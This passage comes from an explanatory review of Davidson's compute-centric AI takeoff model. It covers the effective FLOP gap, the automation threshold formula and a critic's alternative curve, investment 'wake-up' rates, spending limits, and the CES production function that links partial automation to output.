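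| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs; best guess 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within a domain | More than 4 OOMs; best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | Best guess 3 OOMs; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Davidson says he based his estimate of 4 OOMs partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of these entries. If we take horizon length as 5 and IQ as 2.5, the five numerical estimates in the table have a weighted average of 4.2 OOMs, which practical barriers lower slightly. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a median of 3 to 4 OOMs, using a shorter list of the same arguments.

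Schneider-Joseph's most convincing criticism is of this averaging. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the gap is at least 5, and there is no reason to average them to 3.5. He would rely mainly on differences between domains, since they are what the gap is supposed to measure. He adds that the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning may come on top of the spread among language tasks. If each contributes 4 OOMs, the hardest task that requires reinforcement learning could need more than 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task.

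The larger figure slightly overstates Schneider-Joseph's case, because Davidson's gap starts at 20 percent of tasks, not at the single easiest one. Davidson seems to have accepted part of the criticism. The review quotes a single figure of about 4 OOMs from a draft of the table, whereas the later version separates lower bounds from best guesses and includes 8 as a possibility for differences between domains. The later version also uses Moravec's landscape, which Schneider-Joseph had suggested, to explain the gap. But Davidson kept the evidence from brains and single domains in the average.

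Schneider-Joseph thought the model might well underestimate the gap, which would make takeoff slower than predicted. He still saw a good chance of a much faster takeoff, because he took seriously the possibility of a sudden algorithmic advance.

### How the estimate changes with the AGI requirement

This estimate of the gap assumes that the training compute required for AGI is uncertain, so a forecaster who settles on a figure for that requirement must revise the estimate.

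If AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to between 2 and 3 OOMs. AGI would then need 5.5 OOMs more compute than the largest training run of early 2022, and if 20 percent automation needed more than 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be less than 3 OOMs. Kokotajlo, who put the training requirement at 3 × 10^29 FLOP, suggested a gap of 2 OOMs.

If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP or more, the best guess for the gap rises to between 5 and 6 OOMs. A requirement that high would probably mean some tasks need training over very long horizons. AI trained over short horizons could still do plenty of valuable work, so the first 20 percent of tasks need not become much harder to automate. The midpoints of the ranges put the threshold for 20 percent automation at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP when AGI needs 10^30, and 10^32 when it needs 10^36. Raising the AGI requirement by another 2 OOMs, to 10^38,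 increases the 20 percent threshold only to about 3 × 10^32.

The two inputs are therefore correlated when Davidson runs the model with random values. He redraws implausible combinations, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.

### What later evidence says about the eight considerations

AI's abilities have continued to develop unevenly, which supports giving the most weight to differences between domains. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of tasks that the best models could complete with about 50 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This length was roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, though it was growing at a similar rate.

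These lengths have since increased, but the difference between domains can be roughly converted into Davidson's units. If the length doubles every four months, a domain that is 40 to 100 times behind is about two years behind. According to the slides on Davidson's framework, the effective compute of the largest training runs has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year, so a two-year delay corresponds to about 2 OOMs. Both kinds of work in this comparison are done entirely on a computer. METR estimated that Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with less than one doubling a year. A gap of only 1 OOM across the whole economy is hard to reconcile with these estimates, although METR cautioned that its results for individual benchmarks were noisy.

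Some of the unevenness comes from what developers choose to work on. Mathematics and programming suit the training of reasoning models because their answers are easy to check. Other kinds of work may lag because nobody has built good training problems for them. If so, they could catch up without several more OOMs of compute. A measured delay between domains therefore reflects developers' choices as well as differences in the compute required.

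Trent Kannegieter had raised a stronger version of this point in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. He argued that poor data could leave many sectors effectively immune to automation, and that more compute would not give 2020-type models the abstract reasoning that safety-critical jobs need. If he were right, no finite increase in compute would take automation from 20 percent to 100 percent. His evidence on reasoning predates reasoning models and is now out of date. His argument about data is still relevant to robotics and specialised knowledge, where he said good data was scarce. In the discussion below the review, he agreed that synthetic data could help if its individual examples were realistic and it included different cases as often as they occur in the real world.

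The argument from practical barriers looks weaker than it did in 2022. Davidson's example involved an AI that needed its plan in a special format, but current models accept ordinary instructions and documents, so people can hand over one part of a job without rebuilding the rest. Other barriers remain, such as the time it takes to check the AI's work. But if organisations find it easier to use AI for parts of jobs, the training compute needed for 20 percent automation falls and the gap widens.

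The comparisons with brains are still useful as lower bounds on the gap, and the AGI requirement sets an upper bound by definition. If AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP, using them as bounds instead of averaging them with the other evidence moves the best guess from 4 OOMs towards 5. If AGI needs about 10^30 FLOP, the upper bound matters more than any of the evidence about tasks, and 2 to 3 OOMs remains reasonable.

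## From training compute to the share of tasks automated

Under Davidson's best guesses for the AGI requirement and the effective FLOP gap, automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks takes 10^32 effective FLOP and automating all of them takes 10^36. A simulation also needs thresholds for every other share of tasks, including the first few percent, because AI begins to attract investment and speed up research well before it can do 20 percent of tasks.

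### How the model automates a task

The model divides cognitive work into dozens of tasks and gives each one a training threshold. It then simulates the future in short steps, which work like this:

1. The model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run so far. AI can perform every task whose threshold this run has reached.
2. For each of those tasks, the model checks whether there is enough runtime compute for AI to produce more than people were producing. If there is, AI automates the task.
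3. Everyone who was doing the task moves immediately to tasks that AI has not automated.
4. People, machines and AI produce the output of that step, including chips and better algorithms. This output determines how large the next training run can be.

AI has to produce slightly more than people did in step 2 because only then is it worthwhile for all of them to move to other work. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the milestone dates depend on this detail of the economic model. Each task also needs its own amount of runtime compute, but Davidson found that a shortage of it rarely delays automation.

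In Epoch AI's mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the largest training run determines the level of automation separately for goods and services and for research and development (R&D). Davidson sets slightly lower thresholds for automating research on chips and algorithms than for automating the rest of the economy.

He thinks this design fits best with many specialised AI systems. A single general system would have to match people at some tasks with orders of magnitude less computation than at others, which would be strange unless it passed the easier tasks to smaller models.

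### The formula for the thresholds

The code calculates every threshold from the AGI requirement, which it calls "top", and the gap. It starts by taking the seventh root of the gap:

unit = gap^(1/7)

For a gap of 10^4, unit is about 3.7. The thresholds for the general economy are then:

| Share of tasks | Formula | Effective FLOP with Davidson's best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First task | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 1 × 10^30 |
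| 5 percent | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 10 percent | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20 percent | top ÷ unit^7 | 1 × 10^32 |
| 50 percent | top ÷ unit^4 | 5.2 × 10^33 |
| 100 percent | top | 1 × 10^36 |

The 20 percent threshold is always the AGI requirement divided by the gap, because unit^7 equals the gap. For shares between the rows, the code interpolates linearly between the logarithms of the thresholds.

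One of these intermediate shares is particularly important. When AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, the model assumes that investors "wake up" to its potential, and spending on AI starts to grow faster. Six percent is a fifth of the way from 5 to 10 percent, so its threshold is:

log10(threshold) = 30.57 + 0.2 × (31.14 − 30.57) = 30.69

This is about 4.9 × 10^30 effective FLOP, or 1.6 million times the largest training run of early 2022. If each percent of tasks is worth $500 billion a year, AI could by then be doing about $3 trillion of work a year.

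The share of tasks AI can perform rises faster as training compute grows. It is about 9 percent at 10^31 FLOP, 20 percent at 10^32, 38 percent at 10^33, 56 percent at 10^34 and 78 percent at 10^35. Davidson considers this pattern very likely because the most recent orders of magnitude of training compute had made very few tasks automatable, and he expects the gains to grow gradually.

He is less confident about the lower end. The formula puts the first task below the 20 percent threshold by half the gap from 20 to 100 percent, or 2 OOMs with his best guesses. But *Takeoff speeds report* says the distance from about 1 to 20 percent is probably at least as large as that whole gap. On that view, AI could perform 1 percent of tasks at 10^28 FLOP or less.

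Davidson used the shorter distance because the longer one often conflicts with what AI could already do. Suppose AGI needs 10^30 FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs. With the longer distance, AI could perform 1 percent of tasks after a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, and developers had already completed a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Existing AI would then have been able to add well over $500 billion a year to the economy, but its revenues were at most about $100 billion.

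The shorter distance reduces this conflict, but in the same example the formula still implies that AI in early 2022 could already perform about 4 percent of tasks. To keep that figure to 1 percent, the gap can be at most about 3.8 OOMs with the shorter distance, or 2.8 OOMs with the longer one. Davidson's choice therefore lets users enter somewhat wider gaps, but it gives a curve that he doesn't quite believe. He expects other curve shapes to change the results only somewhat, and suspects that the size of the gap matters far more.

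### How harder final tasks make the first tasks easier

Calculating every threshold from the gap has a side effect, which a critic of the model found by examining its code. The 6 percent threshold depends on the gap as well as on the 20 percent threshold:

threshold for 6 percent ≈ threshold for 20 percent ÷ gap^0.33

Suppose a forecaster still expects language models to be enough for the first fifth of tasks, but decides that the hardest tasks will need far more reinforcement learning, which raises the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP. To keep the 20 percent threshold at 10^32 FLOP, the forecaster has to widen the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs. The formula then lowers the 6 percent threshold from 4.9 × 10^30 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks.

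In the simulation, this change brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. AI also reaches 20 percent automation sooner, even though the threshold for that level has not changed, because investment growth speeds up earlier.

Wake-up can come earlier even if the forecaster thinks both 20 percent and full automation require more compute. Kokotajlo's inputs were an AGI requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of 2 OOMs, which put the 20 percent threshold at 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Changing them to 10^33 FLOP and 5 OOMs raises that threshold to 10^28 but lowers the threshold for 6 percent, the point at which wake-up occurs, from about 6.6 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26.

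The critic wrote an alternative curve that avoids this. Its thresholds for the first task, 5 percent and 10 percent are fixed fractions of the 20 percent threshold: 1 percent, 3.7 percent and 14 percent of it. The threshold for half of all tasks is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.5 percent on the AGI requirement and 99.5 percent on the 20 percent threshold. With Davidson's best guesses, the two curves agree at every point in the table. They differ once AGI becomes harder:

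| Share of tasks | Best guesses, either curve | AGI at 10^39 FLOP, Davidson's curve | AGI at 10^39 FLOP, alternative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 1 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^30 |
| 5 percent | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 10 percent | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20 percent | 1 × 10^32 | 1 × 10^32 | 1 × 10^32 |
| 50 percent | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1 × 10^35 | 5.1 × 10^36 |
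| 100 percent | 1 × 10^36 | 1 × 10^39 | 1 × 10^39 |

With the alternative curve, the harder AGI requirement does not move the early milestones, and takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 years with Davidson's curve.

The curves also give different results if AGI turns out to be easier. Suppose 20 percent automation still takes 10^32 FLOP, but an algorithmic trick like chain of thought then lets AI do everything else with almost no extra compute, so the gap shrinks to nearly nothing. Davidson's formula moves every threshold, including the first, up to about 10^32, so wake-up comes three years later than in his best-guess run. Full automation comes a little over a year earlier, and takeoff lasts just over nine months. With the alternative curve, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts about a month longer than with Davidson's formula.

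Davidson replies that thresholds bunched together above 20 percent are likely to be bunched together below it too. This is reasonable if the gap reflects how much tasks vary in general, but much less convincing if the gap is wide because of an obstacle that affects only the hardest tasks, such as the need for long reinforcement learning.

The alternative curve also has a weakness: in the harder scenario, it contradicts the pattern Davidson considers very likely. Going from 10 to 20 percent of tasks takes less than 1 OOM, but going from 20 to 50 percent takes 4.7, so each OOM in the second range makes fewer tasks automatable on average. The critic offered the curve to expose a hidden assumption and did not claim it should replace the original.

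Better evidence about the early thresholds would help more than either formula. A modeller could set the lower end of the curve with a separate input, fitted to what AI already does, such as how much it speeds up programming. Until then, a forecaster who changes the AGI requirement or the gap should check whether the 6 percent threshold has also moved, because an unintended shift can change the date of wake-up by years.

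### A single scale for every task

The rule also assumes that better algorithms help equally with every task. If software doubles in efficiency, the physical compute needed halves for both the easiest and the hardest task, so the gap between them, measured as a ratio, stays the same.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph argues that better algorithms may help more with harder tasks. He cites curves on which the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, so a gap of 4 OOMs in LSTM training compute would be about 3.4 OOMs for transformers. He thinks three more advances of this size might come before AGI, which together with the first would shrink the gap to about 2 OOMs.

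He finds some support in two studies of algorithmic progress, by Hernandez and Brown (2020) and Dorner (2021), in which efficiency tended to double faster on harder tasks. One set of Dorner's results does not clearly show this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, less time will pass between the first and last tasks becoming automatable than a fixed gap implies. The evidence comes from image recognition, games and similar problems, so it is weak support for a claim about all cognitive work.

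### Jumps and pauses

Because the thresholds form a continuous curve, the share of tasks that AI can perform jumps only if effective compute does. Takeoff can still be fast if the gap is narrow and training runs grow rapidly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress is continuous, and about a 60 percent chance that it lasts less than five.

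Separately from these estimates, Davidson gives a roughly 6 percent chance to a sudden jump worth more than ten years of progress. At 0.48 OOMs a year, the rate in his worked example, ten years of progress is nearly 5 OOMs, enough to cross his entire best-guess gap at once. He added about 10 percentage points to the model's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of such jumps.

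The curve has no flat stretches either. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Kannegieter argues that progress may pause at technical problems that more compute does not solve. During a pause, AI would make people more productive, but people would stay in control of any work where mistakes are dangerous. On Davidson's curve, such a pause would be a flat stretch, where increasing training compute makes no further tasks automatable.

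A commenter on the review agreed that scaling existing language models was unlikely to produce AGI, but expected a jump instead of a pause. The commenter thought existing models would help researchers test many more ideas and find a design that reasons much better with far less data and compute. If scaling is not enough, the takeoff in the compute-centric model could therefore be too fast or too slow, depending on how soon somebody finds such a design.

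The rule treats reliability as part of each task's threshold and assumes that AI can either do a task or not, depending on whether it has passed that threshold. Davidson's tasks are small enough that checking the AI's work can be a separate task that people still do. This handles supervision well when checking is quick. When checking takes as long as doing the work, using the AI saves no time, so the task has not passed its threshold under Davidson's definition.

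### A fixed list of tasks

The model uses the tasks of 2020, with their 2020 weights. When answering questions about his report, Davidson agreed with a commenter who guessed that the Industrial Revolution had automated 70 percent or more of earlier work by value. People found new work, and nobody in 1750 could have listed most of today's jobs. Automating 100 percent of the 2020 tasks might likewise leave people with plenty to do, whereas in the model it leaves them with no cognitive work.

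Davidson suggests that users who expect new tasks that AI cannot do should include them in the AGI requirement and make it harder for AI's output on automated tasks to compensate for scarce human work on the others. The critic who examined the code objects that the requirement would then depend on how long takeoff lasts, because a short takeoff leaves little time for new tasks to join the 2020 list, while a long one may add many. Users would have to forecast takeoff before they could choose the inputs for a model that forecasts it. The critic concludes that anyone who expects important new tasks of this kind should not rely on the model.

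New tasks could also increase AI's contribution. Schneider-Joseph expects AI to do kinds of cognitive work that people could never do, and so to add to output and perhaps research before it can do everything people can. The model has no tasks of this kind, so it may understate AI's early effects.

The weights raise a similar problem. When software makes a task cheap, people earn less from doing it, and its weight falls. Schneider-Joseph's example is machine translation, which may have an artificially low value today. He suggested repeating the analysis with the weights of 2000 or 2010 to see how much the results depend on the year chosen.

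*Takeoff speeds report* explains that the model also contains no tasks done by physical labour, and that a better version would separate AI taking over cognitive tasks from robots taking over physical ones. Full automation in the model therefore does not mean that machines can run a factory or build a house without people.

### Delays in using AI and moving workers

The model assumes that AI does a task everywhere as soon as the task passes both of its tests. With Davidson's best guesses, each order of magnitude of effective compute between 10^32 and 10^36 makes about another 20 percent of tasks automatable. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a one-year delay between training an AI and using it, which the model leaves out, would keep actual automation about 10 percentage points below what AI could do.

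The same delay matters far more near the end of takeoff. Davidson reports that one year before full automation, the median doubling times in his simulations are 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar and 0.2 years for software. Together, these give growth of about 2.5 OOMs a year, so a one-year delay would keep AI out of roughly half of all tasks it could do. But growth is this fast only because AI is already doing the research. A one-year delay in AI laboratories and chip companies would make the final acceleration much weaker, though Davidson expects delays there to be short.

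The effect on takeoff also depends on whether the adoption delay changes. A constant delay reduces AI's contribution to its own development and slows takeoff. If organisations adopt strong AI faster than they adopted weak AI, actual use can go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in less time than AI's abilities did.

The model also assumes that people change jobs instantly, so nobody is unemployed until AI has automated every task. Davidson calls this unrealistic, though he thinks it is a fair approximation for a coding assistant that takes over part of a programmer's work, since the programmer spends more time on the rest. The approximation fails for AI that replaces a whole occupation. If AI took over trucking, drivers would need time to retrain, and few of them would end up improving chips or algorithms. Fewer people would then be working on AI than the model assumes, and full automation would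 come later than it predicts.

He expects this to matter less in AI research than in the wider economy, because AI is more likely to take over parts of a researcher's job than the whole of it. But the assumption becomes harder to defend as automation advances. In the model, once 90 percent of cognitive tasks are automated, everyone who used to do cognitive work does the remaining 10 percent. If those tasks require years of training, most people could not switch to them immediately.

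## How partial automation raises investment

AI that can do even a few percent of cognitive work may speed up its own development, because investors can use it to estimate the revenue from more capable AI. The Full Takeoff Model represents their response as a single event, the "wake-up" at 6 percent automation.

Davidson expected a large response because investment was tiny compared with the possible reward. He thought that AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, the AI chip market was then about $20 billion a year. The whole semiconductor industry earned about $550 billion and spent roughly $70 billion of it on research and $130 billion on factories and equipment.

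The 6 percent threshold is a guess. A footnote in the copy on Open Philanthropy's site gives 3 percent instead. Davidson thought governments, militaries and technology companies would recognize AI's potential at the latest when it was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expected this to happen much earlier, after they saw impressive demonstrations.

### What changes after wake-up

Four quantities grow faster after wake-up. The table gives Davidson's best guesses as continuous annual rates, with the range he found plausible.

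| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing used in the largest training run | 110 percent (threefold a year) | 55 to 450 percent |
| Spending on AI chips worldwide | 22 percent (doubling in about 3 years) | 10 to 40 percent |
| Inputs to hardware research | 17 percent | 8 to 35 percent |
| Labour in software research | 25 percent | 15 to 40 percent |

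Hardware research changes far more than software research because its inputs were growing at only about 4 percent a year, while labour in software research was already growing at about 20 percent.

In Davidson's model, "spending on chips" means the number of chips. He assumed that buyers would want more chips after wake-up than manufacturers could make, so he asked how fast production could grow. The model leaves out any rise in chip prices caused by this demand.

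### The historical cases behind the rates

For chip production, Davidson looked for industries that had expanded under very strong demand. In most of the Second World War countries he examined, munitions output grew 20 to 45 percent a year. He discounted this somewhat because those countries could convert existing factories to make munitions, which is not possible for advanced chips.

TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, increased its revenue by 14 percent a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29 percent a year from 2019 to 2021. Building a chip factory takes two to five years. If the number of factories could double in that time, production would grow by 14 to 35 percent a year, though Davidson considered this optimistic. He drew a range from each of these three cases and averaged the midpoints:

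(25 + 22.5 + 17.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 22 percent a year

For hardware research, he looked at the American government's postwar research programmes. Defence research grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew by 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. The chip designer Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, increased their research spending by 17 to 19 percent a year between 2016 and 2021.

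Davidson settled on 17 percent, well above the 2 to 10 percent typical of other research fields. He reasoned that anyone planning a $1 trillion training run would gladly pay $500 billion for research that doubled what each dollar of chips could do. Finding enough skilled people could be harder. He took some encouragement from the number of papers on covid-19, which rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, but he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as established experts.

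The software figure comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated research inputs from the number of authors publishing on machine learning. Adjusted for inflation, these inputs grew by 20 percent a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, and by 36 percent in language processing. Davidson thought the higher figures were implausible and chose 25 percent for the period after wake-up.

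He describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The wartime and space cases are also limited as models for wake-up because governments didn't need to profit from munitions and rockets, whereas private companies would have to earn back much of what they spent on AI.

### Concentrating the world's chips

A developer can also train a larger model by using a bigger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson put the practical limit at about 10 percent of the computing the world's AI chips can do in a year, which a developer would reach by using 30 percent of the chips for four months.

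In 2022 the largest training run was 3 to 4 OOMs below this limit. Davidson expected the gap to shrink to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's total computing grew about fivefold. In the model, training runs therefore grow quickly even before wake-up.

The share used in the largest run grew by about an OOM every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. Davidson assumed a slower rise after wake-up, about an OOM every two years, because splitting one training run across more and more chips is a hard engineering problem. He still thought a rise of two OOMs in a single year was conceivable, since a company might buy most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and train a model with 100 times more compute than any before it. If the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation were only two OOMs, the chips from that purchase could be enough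 to cross it.

### Ceilings on spending

The model caps annual spending on chips at 10 percent of world GDP, or about $10 trillion at the time. Davidson started from the roughly 60 percent of GDP that goes to wages, since computers would be doing work that people are now paid for. He then reduced the figure to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper.

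The largest training run can use at most a tenth of the world's computing, so the limit on spending for it is about 1 percent of world GDP, or $1 trillion. That is roughly four times the limit in Bio Anchors. In most simulations, AGI arrives before spending reaches either limit.

*Takeoff speeds report* caps spending on hardware research at 3 percent of world GDP, while the published summary caps it at 1 percent. Spending that starts at $70 billion and grows 17 percent a year would reach the lower cap in about 15 years and the higher one in about 20. The lower cap could therefore affect a slow takeoff, but would rarely affect a fast one.

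### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Davidson first calculated how long takeoff would last if investment rose but nobody used AI to do research or produce anything. He describes this as a world in which companies build AI only for demonstrations.

His growth rates for the largest run's share are inconsistent. Threefold a year is a continuous rate of 110 percent, but this calculation uses about 75 percent, which is only a little more than a doubling each year. With the lower figure, effective compute initially grows at:

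75 (share of chips) + 22 (number of chips) + 23 (better chips) + 31 (better algorithms) = 151 percent a year

Growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until the largest training run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips. It then falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 OOMs a year because that share can no longer rise.

The term for better chips rises only slowly, because progress in the model depends on cumulative research spending. If annual spending growth jumps from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to grow faster than 10 percent a year. Davidson suspected this made the model too conservative, since companies might double their research budgets immediately and then keep increasing them.

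He used an average of 0.4 OOMs a year for everything except concentration. If concentrating chips supplies 1 OOM of the best-guess gap of 4, the other three factors have to supply the remaining 3:

3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to eight years. The OOM from concentration adds no time because it happens while chip production, chip design and algorithms are also improving. Concentration matters much more when the gap is narrow. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two to three years to cross, since concentration would cover half of it.

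### Why the full simulation takes 12 years

Crossing the same gap takes about 12 years in the full model when AI's contribution to research and output is still excluded. That is an average of about 0.33 OOMs a year, compared with 0.5 in the simple calculation. Davidson attributes the difference to bottlenecks that the simple version ignores, but he doesn't say how much each one adds to the time.

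The notes on Open Philanthropy's site list several factors that limit how quickly investment speeds up AI progress. A better chip design takes time to reach production, because manufacturers may first have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. Developers train on the whole stock of chips, and faster annual production takes time to enlarge that stock, although Davidson found that this delay has only a slight effect. Adding researchers brings a less than proportional increase in progress, so ten researchers achieve more in ten years than a hundred do in one. Improvements also get harder to find as chips and algorithms approach their limits.

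The timing of wake-up probably also explains part of the difference. With Davidson's best guesses, wake-up comes 1.3 OOMs before AI can automate 20 percent of tasks. If the largest run's share then triples every year, an OOM of room for it to grow lasts only about two years, so companies would use up much of that room before takeoff began. If concentration contributed nothing, crossing 4 OOMs at 0.4 OOMs a year would take ten years instead of eight.

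When AI does contribute to research and output, the best-guess takeoff shortens from 12 years to about five. Rising investment alone therefore produces a fairly slow takeoff unless the gap is narrow.

### Why firms would invest

The main weakness of this part of the model is that it does not calculate whether the spending would be profitable. Spending grows at fixed rates, which change at wake-up and then stay the same until spending reaches a ceiling. Davidson concedes that he made "hacky assumptions" about investment instead of modelling firms' incentives.

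AI might create enormous value, but competition between developers could pass most of it to their customers. When answering questions about his report, Davidson said that firms might then be unable to raise the money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after many investors had recognised AI's potential. In the model, spending would keep growing regardless, so the forecast could be too fast.

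The forecast could also be too slow, because it assumes that very high profits would not make investment grow faster. In the economic model *GATE* (2025), investors instead choose how much to spend, and expanding computing capacity quickly is costly.

Fixed rates make the assumptions easy to check. A user who thinks chip production could grow by 40 percent a year can enter that number without forecasting AI companies' profits. But with a fixed rate, the model cannot show whether such growth would make financial sense.

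### Actual investment in AI

By late 2025, AI companies were making spending commitments far larger than the entire AI chip market in Davidson's time. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing infrastructure over the following eight years. That is more than the whole semiconductor industry earned in a year when Davidson was writing, though an eight-year total is not directly comparable with an annual figure.

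Outside investors were also willing to pay. In 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent of the $3 trillion of work a year that AI could do at the 6 percent threshold. Other companies sell AI too, and revenue is only a rough measure of automation. But the difference is so large that investors almost certainly increased their investment before AI was doing 6 percent of cognitive work.

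It is less clear whether investors moved before AI reached the model's threshold of 6 percent, because the threshold measures what AI could readily automate, and firms may not yet have handed over all of that work. Even so, a fixed threshold fits the surge in investment less well than Davidson's expectation that demonstrations would attract investors early.

Spending may have grown faster than computing power, since some of the new money may only have raised the price of scarce chips.

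Companies also divide their computing among many uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The training run cost less than 6 percent of one company's annual computing budget, and a far smaller fraction of the world's. The compute-centric model limits a single run to 10 percent of the world's AI computing.

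An early wake-up has opposing effects on takeoff. It makes chip production and research grow faster sooner, which brings the 20 percent and 100 percent milestones forward. But any concentration of chips that happens before AI reaches 20 percent automation can't help close the gap to 100 percent afterwards. *Takeoff speeds report* points out that scaling up early would therefore rule out the most sudden takeoffs. If GPT-4.5's small share of OpenAI's budget is typical, companies have spent heavily on AI so far but can still concentrate their chips much further.

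## How automating some tasks raises total output

AI that does part of people's work makes the economy larger, and a larger economy can fund larger training runs even if investors are no more willing to invest. The size of this effect depends on how far plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce human work.

Suppose software takes over all the paperwork in a hospital. Doctors have more time, so they treat more patients. But making the software even faster then adds almost nothing, because the number of doctors limits how many patients the hospital can treat. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

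### The production function

Davidson represents weak links with a production function, a formula that turns the work done on each task into total output. He uses one with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a single number sets how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another:

output = (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X₁ is the amount of work done on the first task and w₁ is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. Davidson's best guess for ρ (rho) is −0.5. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a task that AI does in unlimited quantity adds almost nothing to the sum, and the remaining tasks limit total output.

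The lower ρ is, the more output depends on the scarcest task. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, in which enough work on one task can make up for almost any shortage elsewhere. Economists usually state the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.67 when ρ is −0.5. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with unlimited work on some tasks.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives some justification for applying this formula to a whole economy. It starts with firms that need their inputs in fixed proportions and shows that, under additional assumptions, their combined output follows a single CES function.

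### The least and greatest gains

The two limits are easiest to derive for an economy where people do every task without machines and all tasks have equal weight. Let the work done on each task be 1, so output is also 1. AI then automates a share x of the tasks.

1. The people who did those tasks move to the others. The same workforce now covers only 1 − x of the tasks, so the work done on each rises to 1/(1 − x).
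2. AI does at least as much work on each automated task, or people would still be doing some of it. If AI does exactly as much, every task receives 1/(1 − x), and output is 1/(1 − x) too. This is the least gain.
3. If AI does an unlimited amount of work, the automated tasks drop out of the sum. Only the human tasks remain, which gives the greatest gain:

output = ((1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

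When ρ is −0.5, the exponent is 1 + 2 = 3, so the largest gain is the cube of the smallest. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share automated | Least gain, any ρ | Greatest gain, ρ = −0.25 | Greatest gain, ρ = −0.5 | Greatest gain, ρ = −1 | Greatest gain, ρ = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.95 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
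| 75 percent | 4 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 | 10 |

The choice of ρ matters little when AI has automated a fifth of tasks and a great deal when it has automated three quarters.

Actual output falls between the limits, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and ρ is −0.5. If AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, output is 4.6 times the original. If AI does a hundred times as much, output is 6.6 times the original, and more AI work can't raise it past 8 times.

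In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task does not raise productivity at first. Firms replace people with machines when the two cost the same, and productivity rises later as the machines improve faster than people do. In Davidson's model, the gain is immediate because a task becomes automatable when a training run passes a threshold, and by then there is usually more than enough computing power to do the task with AI.

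### Tasks that only capital can do

The Full Takeoff Model also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they require machines, buildings and equipment. This physical capital sets a second limit on output. If it accounts for a share α of output and its quantity stays fixed, unlimited cognitive work can raise output by at most:

greatest gain = (1/α)^(1/(−ρ))

Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGI with no new capital would multiply GDP by about 6. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* gives about 4. Both figures fit the formula if capital's share is one half, since it gives 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 5.7 when ρ is −0.4. The other half goes to labour, and Davidson treats all of it as cognitive, which he concedes slightly overstates the cognitive share.

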